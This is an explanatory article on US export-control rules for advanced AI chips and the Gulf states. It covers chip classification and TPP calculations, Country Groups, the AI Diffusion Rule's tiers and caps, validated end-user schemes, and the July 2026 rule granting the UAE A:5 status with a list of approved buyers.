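# Trusted-partner status for AI chip exports and the Gulf states' access to American hardware

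## Export licences for AI chips and what "trusted" means in law

Trusted-partner status for AI chip exports is an informal name for arrangements under which the United States lets chosen foreign buyers receive advanced AI chips without a separate licence for each sale. AI chips are processors built to do the vast numbers of simple multiplications needed to train and run AI models, and large data centres install them by the tens of thousands. American companies design most of the leading chips, so US export rules strongly affect who can build such data centres elsewhere. In July 2026 the United States gave this status to a few approved bodies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The other five Gulf monarchies, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, still depend on individual licences.

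Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States regulates AI chips as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department regulates most weapons separately under the Arms Export Control Act.

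The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, with China as the target. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's defence modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", the pooling of civilian and military technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained more fully that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Because the same model of chip can serve a hospital or a missile laboratory, the case for control rests on what a buyer might do with it, and the law therefore focuses heavily on who the buyer is.

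### Classifying the chip

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each to a cloud company in Riyadh. The exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive and use it, what they will use it for, and whether a standing exception removes the need for a licence.

An exporter first finds the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, so a chip is still controlled when it is exported inside a server. Both of these entries have two classes. Class "a" covers the most powerful chips, including those that companies use to train large models, and class "b" covers a band of less powerful chips.

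The main test is a figure called total processing performance (TPP). In simple terms it is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The regulations express it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. Chip makers usually count these two operations separately in their advertised speeds, so an exporter who starts from an advertised speed leaves out the 2.

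For the H100, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and a datasheet from Nvidia puts the speed without it at half as much. The EAR calculation uses the speed without sparsity:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832

The limit for class "a" is 4,800, and the H100's score is more than three times that. The chip performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the result is again 15,832. Multiplying by bit length thus keeps a chip's rating from depending on which precision its maker quotes. A second test, for performance density, covers smaller chips with a lot of computing power for their size. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can fall into class "a" if it is dense enough. The H100 dates from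 2022, and Nvidia's later data-centre chips exceed the limit by wider margins.

Licence applicants must also add up the TPP of every chip in their order and state the total, according to the EAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces. One eight-chip server has a total TPP of 126,656, and a thousand of them have about 127 million.

### The destination and the Country Groups

The EAR also sort destinations into Country Groups, and one country can belong to several. Group A contains favoured destinations, with the most favoured in A:5. Group B is a long list of countries eligible for ordinary trade concessions. Group D covers countries of particular concern, with subgroups for national security (D:1), nuclear matters (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). China is in D:5.

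Before July 2026, all six Gulf monarchies were in Group B and also in D:3 and D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in both Group B and Group D. Being in both groups gave each country some concessions and withheld others. For example, BIS's Federal Register notice of the July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), says that an exporter could not use the usual exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled for missile technology reasons at a defence trade show in the UAE. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) describes the UAE's old position as that of a close security partner "treated, on paper, like a serious diversion risk".

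In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except those also in A:5 or the next most favoured group, A:6. The change took effect on 17 November 2023 and brought the Gulf into the chip controls. BIS said the wider scope was necessary "to address diversion concerns" from these destinations to China and Macau. Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or country not authorised to have them.

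The Gulf states came under chip licensing because they were in Country Group D:4, a list officials had drawn up over missile concerns. BIS did not publish a separate finding that countries such as Kuwait or Oman had leaked AI chips. The choice of list also had some odd effects. The new requirement did not cover Taiwan, whose only Group D listing is D:3, or Israel, which is in D:4 but also in A:6. A D:4 listing is a rough proxy for the risk that chips will reach China, and much of the later argument over the Gulf has been about what to use instead.

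A licence requirement still allows exports that officials approve. Under the 2023 rule, officials were to presume approval for most of the newly covered destinations, and denial for China, Macau, other D:5 countries and companies headquartered there. The Riyadh buyer therefore stood a good chance under the rule, but approvals for the Gulf slowed sharply under President Biden while officials worked on a global policy, according to a Bloomberg report that The Star carried as *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* in October 2025.

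That global policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and imposed a worldwide licence requirement for class "a" chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but has never formally removed it, so BIS's practice differs from the text of the EAR. According to the law firm Covington, BIS in effect enforces the destination requirement as it stood before January 2025, which covers D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries outside the favoured groups. Shipping H100s to Riyadh therefore requires a licence under both the text and the practice. An exporter shipping them to Portugal relies on an enforcement policy that BIS could change without rewriting the regulations.

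### The buyer, the use and the exceptions

The EAR have separate names for the parties that a sale may have. The purchaser pays for the goods, and an intermediate consignee, such as a freight company, handles them on the way. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives them, and the end user is the party that finally uses them. In the simplest case the Riyadh cloud company is purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user, but when resellers or subsidiaries are involved, different companies often fill these roles.

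BIS applies the licence requirement anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Riyadh therefore faces a much harder test than a Saudi firm in the same city. Exporters have to check who owns the customer, and BIS has published questions that help. One set, in the Federal Register (2025), is a vetting form for chip factories taking orders from certain chip designers. The questions include whether the customer lacks a website, whether any company in its ownership chain has its headquarters in China or Macau, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price. A "yes" to any of these is a warning sign that the seller has to resolve, and the same signs are useful to anyone selling servers.

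An export can require a licence because of its intended use, even if the destination and customer would not require one. Since May 2025, BIS has warned that a licence may be required when a seller knows that a customer will use advanced chips to train AI models for parties based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely avoid asking about the use. Renting out chips over a network complicates this further, because someone in another country can use them without the hardware moving.

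Last, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which permits the export of a controlled item without an application if set conditions are met. The exceptions for Group B countries include one for shipments below a certain value and another for certain software and technology under a written assurance about re-export. A much broader exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers sensitive goods going to favoured countries. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), stresses that STA "is not a blanket authorization". The item, destination, end user and end use must all qualify, and the parties must exchange notices and certifications and keep records. The exceptions for ordinary Group B trade do not cover the most powerful AI chips, so the manufacturer in this example must apply for a licence.

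Using a licence exception is different from having no licence requirement. A seller using the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception is still exporting a controlled item and must meet the exception's conditions. If the destination-based licence requirement does not apply to a buyer, the seller needs neither a licence nor an exception on that ground. The checks on end users and end uses apply in both cases.

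### Chips made or resold abroad

Nvidia's chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip can qualify if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as a design tool, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the direct product of such technology. If the chip also reaches the performance thresholds and is going to a destination or company that the rule covers, the seller needs permission from the US government, even when the seller, the factory and the buyer are all foreign.

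In October 2023, BIS extended both this rule and the licence requirement to more countries. The rule could already cover a Taiwanese factory's shipment of such chips to China, and after the change it could also cover a shipment to Dubai or Doha. The rule works because advanced chip production depends heavily on American design software and manufacturing equipment, and it would not cover a supply chain that used neither.

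Export controls also apply after delivery. A re-export is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, as when a Dubai distributor sends servers on to Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, as when the distributor sells the servers to a second company in Dubai. Either can require a new licence, even though no American company takes part. These later transactions account for much of the difficulty of enforcement, because BIS sees the first sale in the exporter's paperwork but may never learn of the second.

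### Defence titles and export status

The chip rules have no category called "trusted ally", although politicians often describe the Gulf states that way. The United States does give friendly states formal titles, two of which are common in the Gulf.

A Major Non-NATO Ally is a country outside NATO that qualifies for certain privileges in defence trade and cooperation, such as joint military research. DLA Piper (2025) lists Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar among the countries with this status. Saudi Arabia joined them on 13 January 2026 through the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-03* (2026), which applies for the purposes of the Foreign Assistance Act and the Arms Export Control Act, neither of which governs AI chips. The House Republican Policy Committee's *U.S.-Saudi Arabia Partnership* also attributes the status to foreign-assistance and defence law, and control of AI exports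 to the Export Control Reform Act.

The UAE has a different title, Major Defense Partner, which the United States gave it on 23 September 2024. Only India also held the title at that time. Its purpose was closer military cooperation, including joint training and exercises. Morgan Lewis points out that the title does not by itself authorise any export of dual-use goods or arms.

| Gulf state | Country Groups before July 2026 | Country Groups after July 2026 | US defence title |
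|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally |
| Kuwait | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally |
| Oman | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | None on DLA Piper's November 2025 list |
| Qatar | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally |
| Saudi Arabia | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | Major Non-NATO Ally (January 2026) |
| UAE | B, D:3, D:4 | B, A:5 | Major Defense Partner (September 2024) |

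Oman has neither title, yet it has the same export status as Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, which have been Major Non-NATO Allies for years. Saudi Arabia's designation did not move it out of D:4. The UAE stayed in D:4 for more than 21 months after becoming a Major Defense Partner, and left only when BIS amended the EAR. BIS cited the partnership as one of its reasons for the amendment, so the title may well have helped the UAE's case, but it did not by itself change the country's export status. Outside the Gulf, Austria, Ireland and Switzerland have favourable export status as members of A:5, although none of them is in NATO or on the list of Major Non-NATO Allies.

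A:5 is thus the only one of the three in the export rules. Most A:5 countries also take part in several international agreements on controlling sensitive exports, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. The current table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the UAE in Group A only under A:5, with no mark for any of these agreements. Semafor reported in *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) that no other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has the same treatment. BIS still requires a licence to export AI chips to any buyer in the UAE that it has not approved.

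### Countries, companies, data centres and transactions

US officials can trust a country, a company, a data centre or a single transaction, and trusting one does not imply trusting the others.

Trust in a country depends largely on whether its government has export controls, enforces them and cooperates with American investigators. For the UAE, BIS cited the country's trade control system and the American export control officer stationed there. But in the Federal Register notice, BIS also acknowledged the risk that illicit procurement networks will exploit the UAE's position as a logistics hub. A favourable status for a whole country covers both careful and careless firms, which is a good reason to assess each company as well.

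Trust in a company depends on its owners, partners and record. BIS has long had a category of validated end users, foreign companies that it vets in advance, and the UAE's list of approved bodies is a similar scheme for one country. The best-known Emirati company on that list is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group that works with Microsoft and OpenAI. The Star reported that G42's partnership with Microsoft rested largely on G42's promise to unwind its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei. Core42, G42's cloud computing subsidiary, is listed separately. MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi state, is not on the list, although BIS has said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the firm. Vetting can become outdated because a company's owners and customers can change afterwards.

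Trusting a data centre is narrower than trusting a company. Officials can inspect the building, count the chips, and set conditions on who enters and who has remote access. Approval of a company need not be tied to a place. BIS gave no address in its entries for G42 and Core42, for example. A secure building is still of limited use if the operator rents its computing power to the wrong customer.

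An individual licence limits trust to one transaction, with named parties, a stated quantity and any conditions BIS attaches. It is the slowest of these methods but gives officials the most control over each shipment. In October 2025, BIS used that control to license several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE but none for G42. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company founded in 2025 to build data centres and AI models, still has to obtain its American chips through individual licences.

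## Earlier schemes for trusted buyers: approved data centres and country tiers

Before the UAE gained its special status in July 2026, the United States had designed two general systems for supplying AI chips to foreign buyers it trusted. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered to approve individual data centres in advance. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could import. Two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

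### Approving a data centre in advance

BIS had used its validated end user programme for companies in China and India since at least 2007. In 2024 it opened the programme to data centres in any country to which AI chip exports required a licence, except countries in Country Group D:5 (Federal Register, 2024). Data centres in all six Gulf monarchies could therefore apply. Approval covered most of the controlled goods that a data centre needs, not only the chips.

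The process worked as follows:

1. The data centre, or a company that wanted to sell to it, applied to BIS. The application listed current and potential customers and any dealings with parties under US sanctions or export restrictions. It also described the building's security, the network, staff access and how much computing power each use required.
2. The host country's government gave the United States assurances that the technology would be safe and secure. The applicant's government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments to do this.
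3. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, which Commerce chairs according to BIS, reviewed the application. It looked at the applicant's compliance record and business relationships and at the host country's own export controls, and it could ask for an inspection before deciding.
4. If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter setting out the permitted items and the conditions, and added the data centre to a public list in the regulations.
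5. Exporters could then ship without individual licences, once the data centre had certified how it would use the goods.
6. Every six months the data centre reported its stock of chips, when they had arrived, who its customers were and what those customers used the computing power for.

BIS tailored the conditions to each case. It could require a data centre to admit US inspectors, to refuse access to anyone working for a company on the Entity List (BIS's list of restricted foreign parties), and to keep the computing power it supplied to countries of concern below a threshold. BIS gave no general figure for that threshold. The operator could move chips between its own approved sites in the country, but it needed separate permission to pass them to another company or send them abroad. BIS could change, suspend or revoke the approval. A rejected applicant could still apply for individual licences.

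The reports on customers improved on an ordinary licence because they also covered rented computing power. But the operator supplied the information, and BIS had few people to check it. A customer list also shows who signed the contract, but not necessarily who is behind the customer. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, for all kinds of goods, and wanted 65.

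It is unclear whether any Gulf operator ever gained this approval. BIS expected only about ten applications, and the Diffusion Rule changed the programme little more than three months after it began. In October 2025, BIS approved Nvidia chips for the UAE under individual licences, which a validated data centre would not have needed, so those buyers probably lacked the status. Another Gulf company could have had it.

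### The three tiers

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful class of AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement for some destinations. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 other places, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, and officials still presumed they would refuse licences for this tier. All other countries, including the six Gulf monarchies, were in the middle tier.

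BIS chose the top-tier countries based on whether their governments had taken measures to stop diversion and whether local companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies. The list was shorter than Country Group A:5. Austria and Switzerland, for example, were in A:5 but were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia.

A company headquartered and located in the top tier could buy chips without a licence if it signed a certificate in which it promised not to pass the chips to companies outside the tier, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

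### The caps, converted into chips

The options in the middle tier depended on the size of the order. Suppose the cloud company in Riyadh wanted 1,000 H100s. At 15,832 each, their total processing performance (TPP) comes to about 15.8 million, which was within a small-order exception of 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

That is about 212 servers of eight chips each. The seller had to ship to the buyer without going through a distributor, and to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 202 H100s) or more. The buyer had to certify that it had not exceeded its annual limit.

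BIS applied the limit to a buyer's ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But ten separately owned front companies could together have ordered nearly 17,000 H100s a year, as long as BIS did not notice the connection.

For 20,000 H100s, the Riyadh company would have needed an individual licence, and its order would have counted towards a cap for Saudi Arabia of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

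790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

This one order would have used about 40% of the country's allocation. Officials would presume approval until the licensed total reached the cap, then refuse further applications. To stop companies from reserving quota they did not need, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year.

Every country in the middle tier had the same cap, so Bahrain could import as much as India. The United States could as much as double the cap, to about 99,800 H100s, for a government that gave it suitable security assurances. The regulations included a list for such countries, but it was empty when BIS published the rule, according to the copy of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

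BIS set the cap in TPP, so the computing power it allowed did not grow as chips improved. With a chip twice as powerful as the H100, a country would have reached its limit after about 25,000. But BIS counted only the chips it had licensed, which left out smuggled ones. It also stopped counting chips after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". If an owner reported a chip as lost, the country could have imported another, even if the first had really gone to China.

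### Universal and national validated users

The Riyadh company would have had to become a national validated end user to buy 100,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule split the October 2024 data-centre programme into two kinds of approval. National status let a company build in one named country and was open to companies from the middle tier. Universal status let a company from the top tier build almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

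A national validated user had its own limit, which rose over time:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
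| National validated user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National validated user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

By 2027 one validated company could have had more than six times as much computing power as all the unvalidated buyers in its country could import under the cap. A country could also have several validated companies, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips did not count towards the national cap. The Diffusion Rule therefore set no absolute limit on the computing power in a Gulf state. The national cap applied to buyers that BIS had not vetted, and was partly meant to push them to apply for validation.

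Universal validated users could place no more than 25% of all the AI computing power they owned outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could have put 250,000 in the middle tier as a whole and 70,000 in the UAE. A large American cloud company could therefore build in Abu Dhabi without an Emirati partner and without using any of the UAE's cap.

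The security requirements were stricter and more specific than in October 2024. A validated company had to meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services, have an outside assessor confirm this every year, and keep its servers in windowless rooms. It had to show that it did not rely on advanced chips or certain network equipment from Chinese companies. It also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. National applicants had to explain how they could prove that their chips were still in the country. One method BIS suggested was measuring how quickly the chips responded to a nearby secure server. Because signals take time to travel, a fast reply shows that the chip cannot be far away.

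National status also required an arrangement between the two governments, and BIS could withdraw the company's status if either government ended that arrangement. A well-run Saudi company could therefore have lost its access over a dispute it had no part in.

Nor did BIS rely on quantities alone. The Diffusion Rule placed a new control on the weights (the learned numerical settings) of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Validated users could not train such models outside the top tier without permission, although they could run them for customers. The national cap would not have been enough to prevent it. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If one buyer had held a country's whole allocation and achieved 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, it would have needed:

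10²⁶ ÷ (49,900 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

### The dispute over caps

BIS argued for caps on the grounds that training advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months. A buyer with a few hundred cannot do it, so BIS could leave small sales largely alone and concentrate on the big clusters. It also argued that exporting the means to build advanced models always carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is vetted and the country is an ally. A cap limits the damage if officials misjudge a buyer.

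BIS also wanted the United States to have time to study the dangers of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread abroad. It therefore set the limits for national validated users about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It based these limits on a forecast that it made in January 2025 and fixed until 2027. If clusters grew faster than forecast, the limits would hold foreign companies further back than BIS intended.

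Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that critics thought the restrictions too broad and feared that foreign competitors would fill the gap and catch up with American companies. If those competitors could supply comparable chips in quantity within the three years of the caps, the United States would lose customers and its control over them. Otherwise, a capped country would mostly have to wait or accept vetting.

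The tiers gave friendly governments grounds for complaint too. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a server moved from Germany to Poland would have gone down a tier. The Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who favours strict controls on China, supported dropping the rule because it risked harming American technology exports to allies.

In July 2025 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Mike Rounds asked the administration to reinstate the AI Diffusion Rule's provisions against misuse and against moving critical AI infrastructure offshore, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home is an obvious example of a provision against offshoring.

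### A rule in force that nobody enforced

In May 2025 BIS called the Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule but left the text in the regulations. Companies did not know how far to rely on that instruction. A month later, one consultant was still not comfortable advising clients to ignore the restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025).

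Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS should have submitted the change to Congress. BIS replied that it had only begun to repeal the Diffusion Rule and was using its discretion over enforcement in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected that argument on 12 May 2026. GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that a blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. GAO did not tell BIS to start enforcing the caps, but the law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had no legally valid exemption from the rule and had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

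For the Gulf, the decision removed the caps but not the older licence requirement, so officials could approve 100,000 chips for Saudi Arabia or none, with no published figure to guide them. Smaller buyers may have been worse off, because GAO concluded that the rights the rule created no longer applied in practice, and neither did the obligations. On that view, the Riyadh company could no longer rely on the small-order exception for its 1,000 H100s and had to apply for a licence.

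The decision also weakened controls that BIS meant to keep. The Diffusion Rule had moved the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into its new worldwide requirement for the most powerful chips. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was no longer clear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary still needed a licence in a country such as Malaysia, because there was no separate licence requirement for exports to Malaysia at the time.

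BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026. It stated that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies had applied throughout because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. It added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations to stop using their chips.

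The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took the guidance as evidence that American firms had sold chips illicitly to Chinese companies abroad (FDD, 2026). Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The guidance supports the officials on what the law required, but it does not show that exporters understood the requirement or that BIS enforced it. The concession to existing users suggests that BIS thought some chips might already be held by companies that should not have them. At a House hearing in July, the Republican Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about Chinese companies keeping such chips, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. The gap mattered less in the Gulf, where the destination itself still triggered a licence requirement.

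A separate rule had a similar problem. It requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, but the presumption has little effect if the chip does not need a licence. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren argued that BIS had inadvertently undermined the rule by not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

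### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS came closest to a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule in early 2026, when a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" entered review by other government departments on 26 February. The draft would have required American permission for almost all AI chip exports, regardless of destination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). In that respect it was as broad as the Diffusion Rule.

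Under the draft, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, officials considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. These details come from a document seen by Reuters and described in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

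The lower figure is close to the 99,800 H100s that a middle-tier country could have had under the Diffusion Rule in return for government assurances. But the draft, as Reuters described it, counted chips rather than TPP, so 100,000 newer chips would have provided far more computing power. Investment was the larger change, because the Diffusion Rule's conditions for buyers were meant to make diversion less likely, and money spent on a data centre in Texas does nothing to keep chips in Riyadh from reaching China. The investment would have been a price for access, which Gulf states with large investment funds could have paid more easily than most countries.

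The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. A US official said it "was always a draft and remains a draft". Three days later, another part of the department launched the American AI Exports Program, which Fudan University describes as a separate initiative.

By 5 June BIS had still not issued the replacement it had promised a year earlier, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In July BIS created the list of approved bodies for the UAE, and Kessler did not mention a replacement in his prepared testimony that month. Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

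| Design | What is trusted | What is capped | Who checks | How trust is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre validated end user, October 2024 | A company at named sites | No general cap; BIS could set conditions on customers' computing power | Four US departments before approval; BIS afterwards, through reports and inspections | BIS changes, suspends or revokes the approval |
| Diffusion Rule, top tier | A country and the companies based there | No national cap | The buyer certifies; BIS receives certificates for large purchases | BIS removes the country from the list |
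| Diffusion Rule, middle-tier licence | One transaction | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to double with government assurances | US officials, for each application | Officials refuse new licences, as a matter of policy once the cap is reached |
| Universal validated user | A company from the top tier, across many countries | 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and 7% in any one country there; 50% abroad for US companies | Outside assessors and BIS | BIS revokes the status, or the right to operate in one country |
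| National validated user | A company in one country, with its government's backing | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | Outside assessors, BIS and the host government's arrangement with the United States | BIS revokes the status, including when either government ends the arrangement |
| Small-order exception | Any buyer outside Macau and D:5 without a parent company there | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | The buyer certifies; the seller notifies BIS | No individual approval to withdraw; the exception stops at the annual limit |
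| Draft of early 2026 | A buyer whose government gives assurances or whose country invests | No fixed cap reported; conditions increased with the size of the order | US officials, for each application | Never took effect |

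## The July 2026 rule that lets approved UAE buyers import chips without licences

On 10 July 2026, BIS issued a rule, effective the same day, that moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. The rule also created Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, which lists the approved bodies that can receive AI chips without a licence.

BIS let exporters use more licence exceptions and exempted certain recipients from the licence requirement for chips. It kept military goods, satellites and AI hardware on the list of controlled items. Some press reports nonetheless described these goods as licence-free for the UAE as a whole, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

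The reasons for the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) include the defence partnership and the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The bureau also linked the chip approvals to a May 2025 AI agreement, in which the UAE promised to invest in American AI infrastructure. The public had no chance to comment on a draft, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the normal procedure for federal regulations.

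### Leaving Groups D:3 and D:4

An item that needed a licence for the UAE before July generally still needs a licence or an exception, but more exceptions are now available. BIS's Federal Register notice lists seven that it opened or widened, covering temporary exports, supplies for governments and international organisations, certain software, aircraft and ships, baggage, cybersecurity products and some re-exports from other countries. For example, an American company's staff can now bring equipment controlled for missile technology reasons into the UAE as tools of their trade, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

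These seven exceptions do not depend on the list of approved bodies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* that private companies may qualify for some of them without being on the list. Companies outside the list gain mainly in goods controlled for missile technology or chemical and biological weapons reasons. Squire Patton Boggs therefore goes too far in writing that such companies gain nothing from the UAE's reclassification.

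Exporters could not previously use the cybersecurity exception to supply intrusion software and network surveillance tools to government bodies in Group D countries. Squire Patton Boggs notes that Emirati government bodies now appear to be eligible, although BIS said in its notice only that "additional provisions" of the exception will become available. Exporters still have to meet the exception's other conditions.

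Leaving D:4 also ended some controls on the UAE's missile and drone projects. Before July, exporters needed a licence for even ordinary components if they knew the components were for an Emirati rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km. Similar limits applied to the help Americans could give such projects. Neither restriction now applies to the UAE, although controlled drones and parts still need a licence or an exception. The State Department's separate controls on weapons have not changed.

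### Joining A:5 with a restriction

Buyers in an A:5 country can normally receive many sensitive goods under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception. For the UAE, BIS added a restriction that applies to no other A:5 country. An exporter can use STA only if Supplement No. 8 lists the ultimate consignee and every end user as approved for STA.

STA is available for goods controlled for reasons including national security, nuclear non-proliferation and regional stability. It also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national, such as an Emirati engineer working in Texas. Before shipping, the exporter must tell the recipient each item's classification under the EAR and get a signed statement from them. For some complete military vehicles, ships and aircraft, someone must first ask BIS to make the item eligible, according to Morrison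 Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

BIS said STA would benefit oil and gas production, desalination and nuclear power as well as defence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026), also expects American oil and gas suppliers to benefit. But state-owned companies dominate these industries in the UAE, and BIS's approval of the government does not cover them. For example, a supplier to the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) cannot use STA until BIS adds ADNOC to the list. Much of the benefit BIS described therefore depends on approvals it had not yet given when it issued the rule.

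The UAE is also unusual in A:5 because it belongs to none of the four main international export control regimes. These are:

- the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use goods
- the Missile Technology Control Regime
- the Australia Group, for chemical and biological weapons
- the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India, another A:5 country, belongs to three of the four. Members agree on common lists of goods to control and tell each other about sales they have refused, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to get the goods from another member country.

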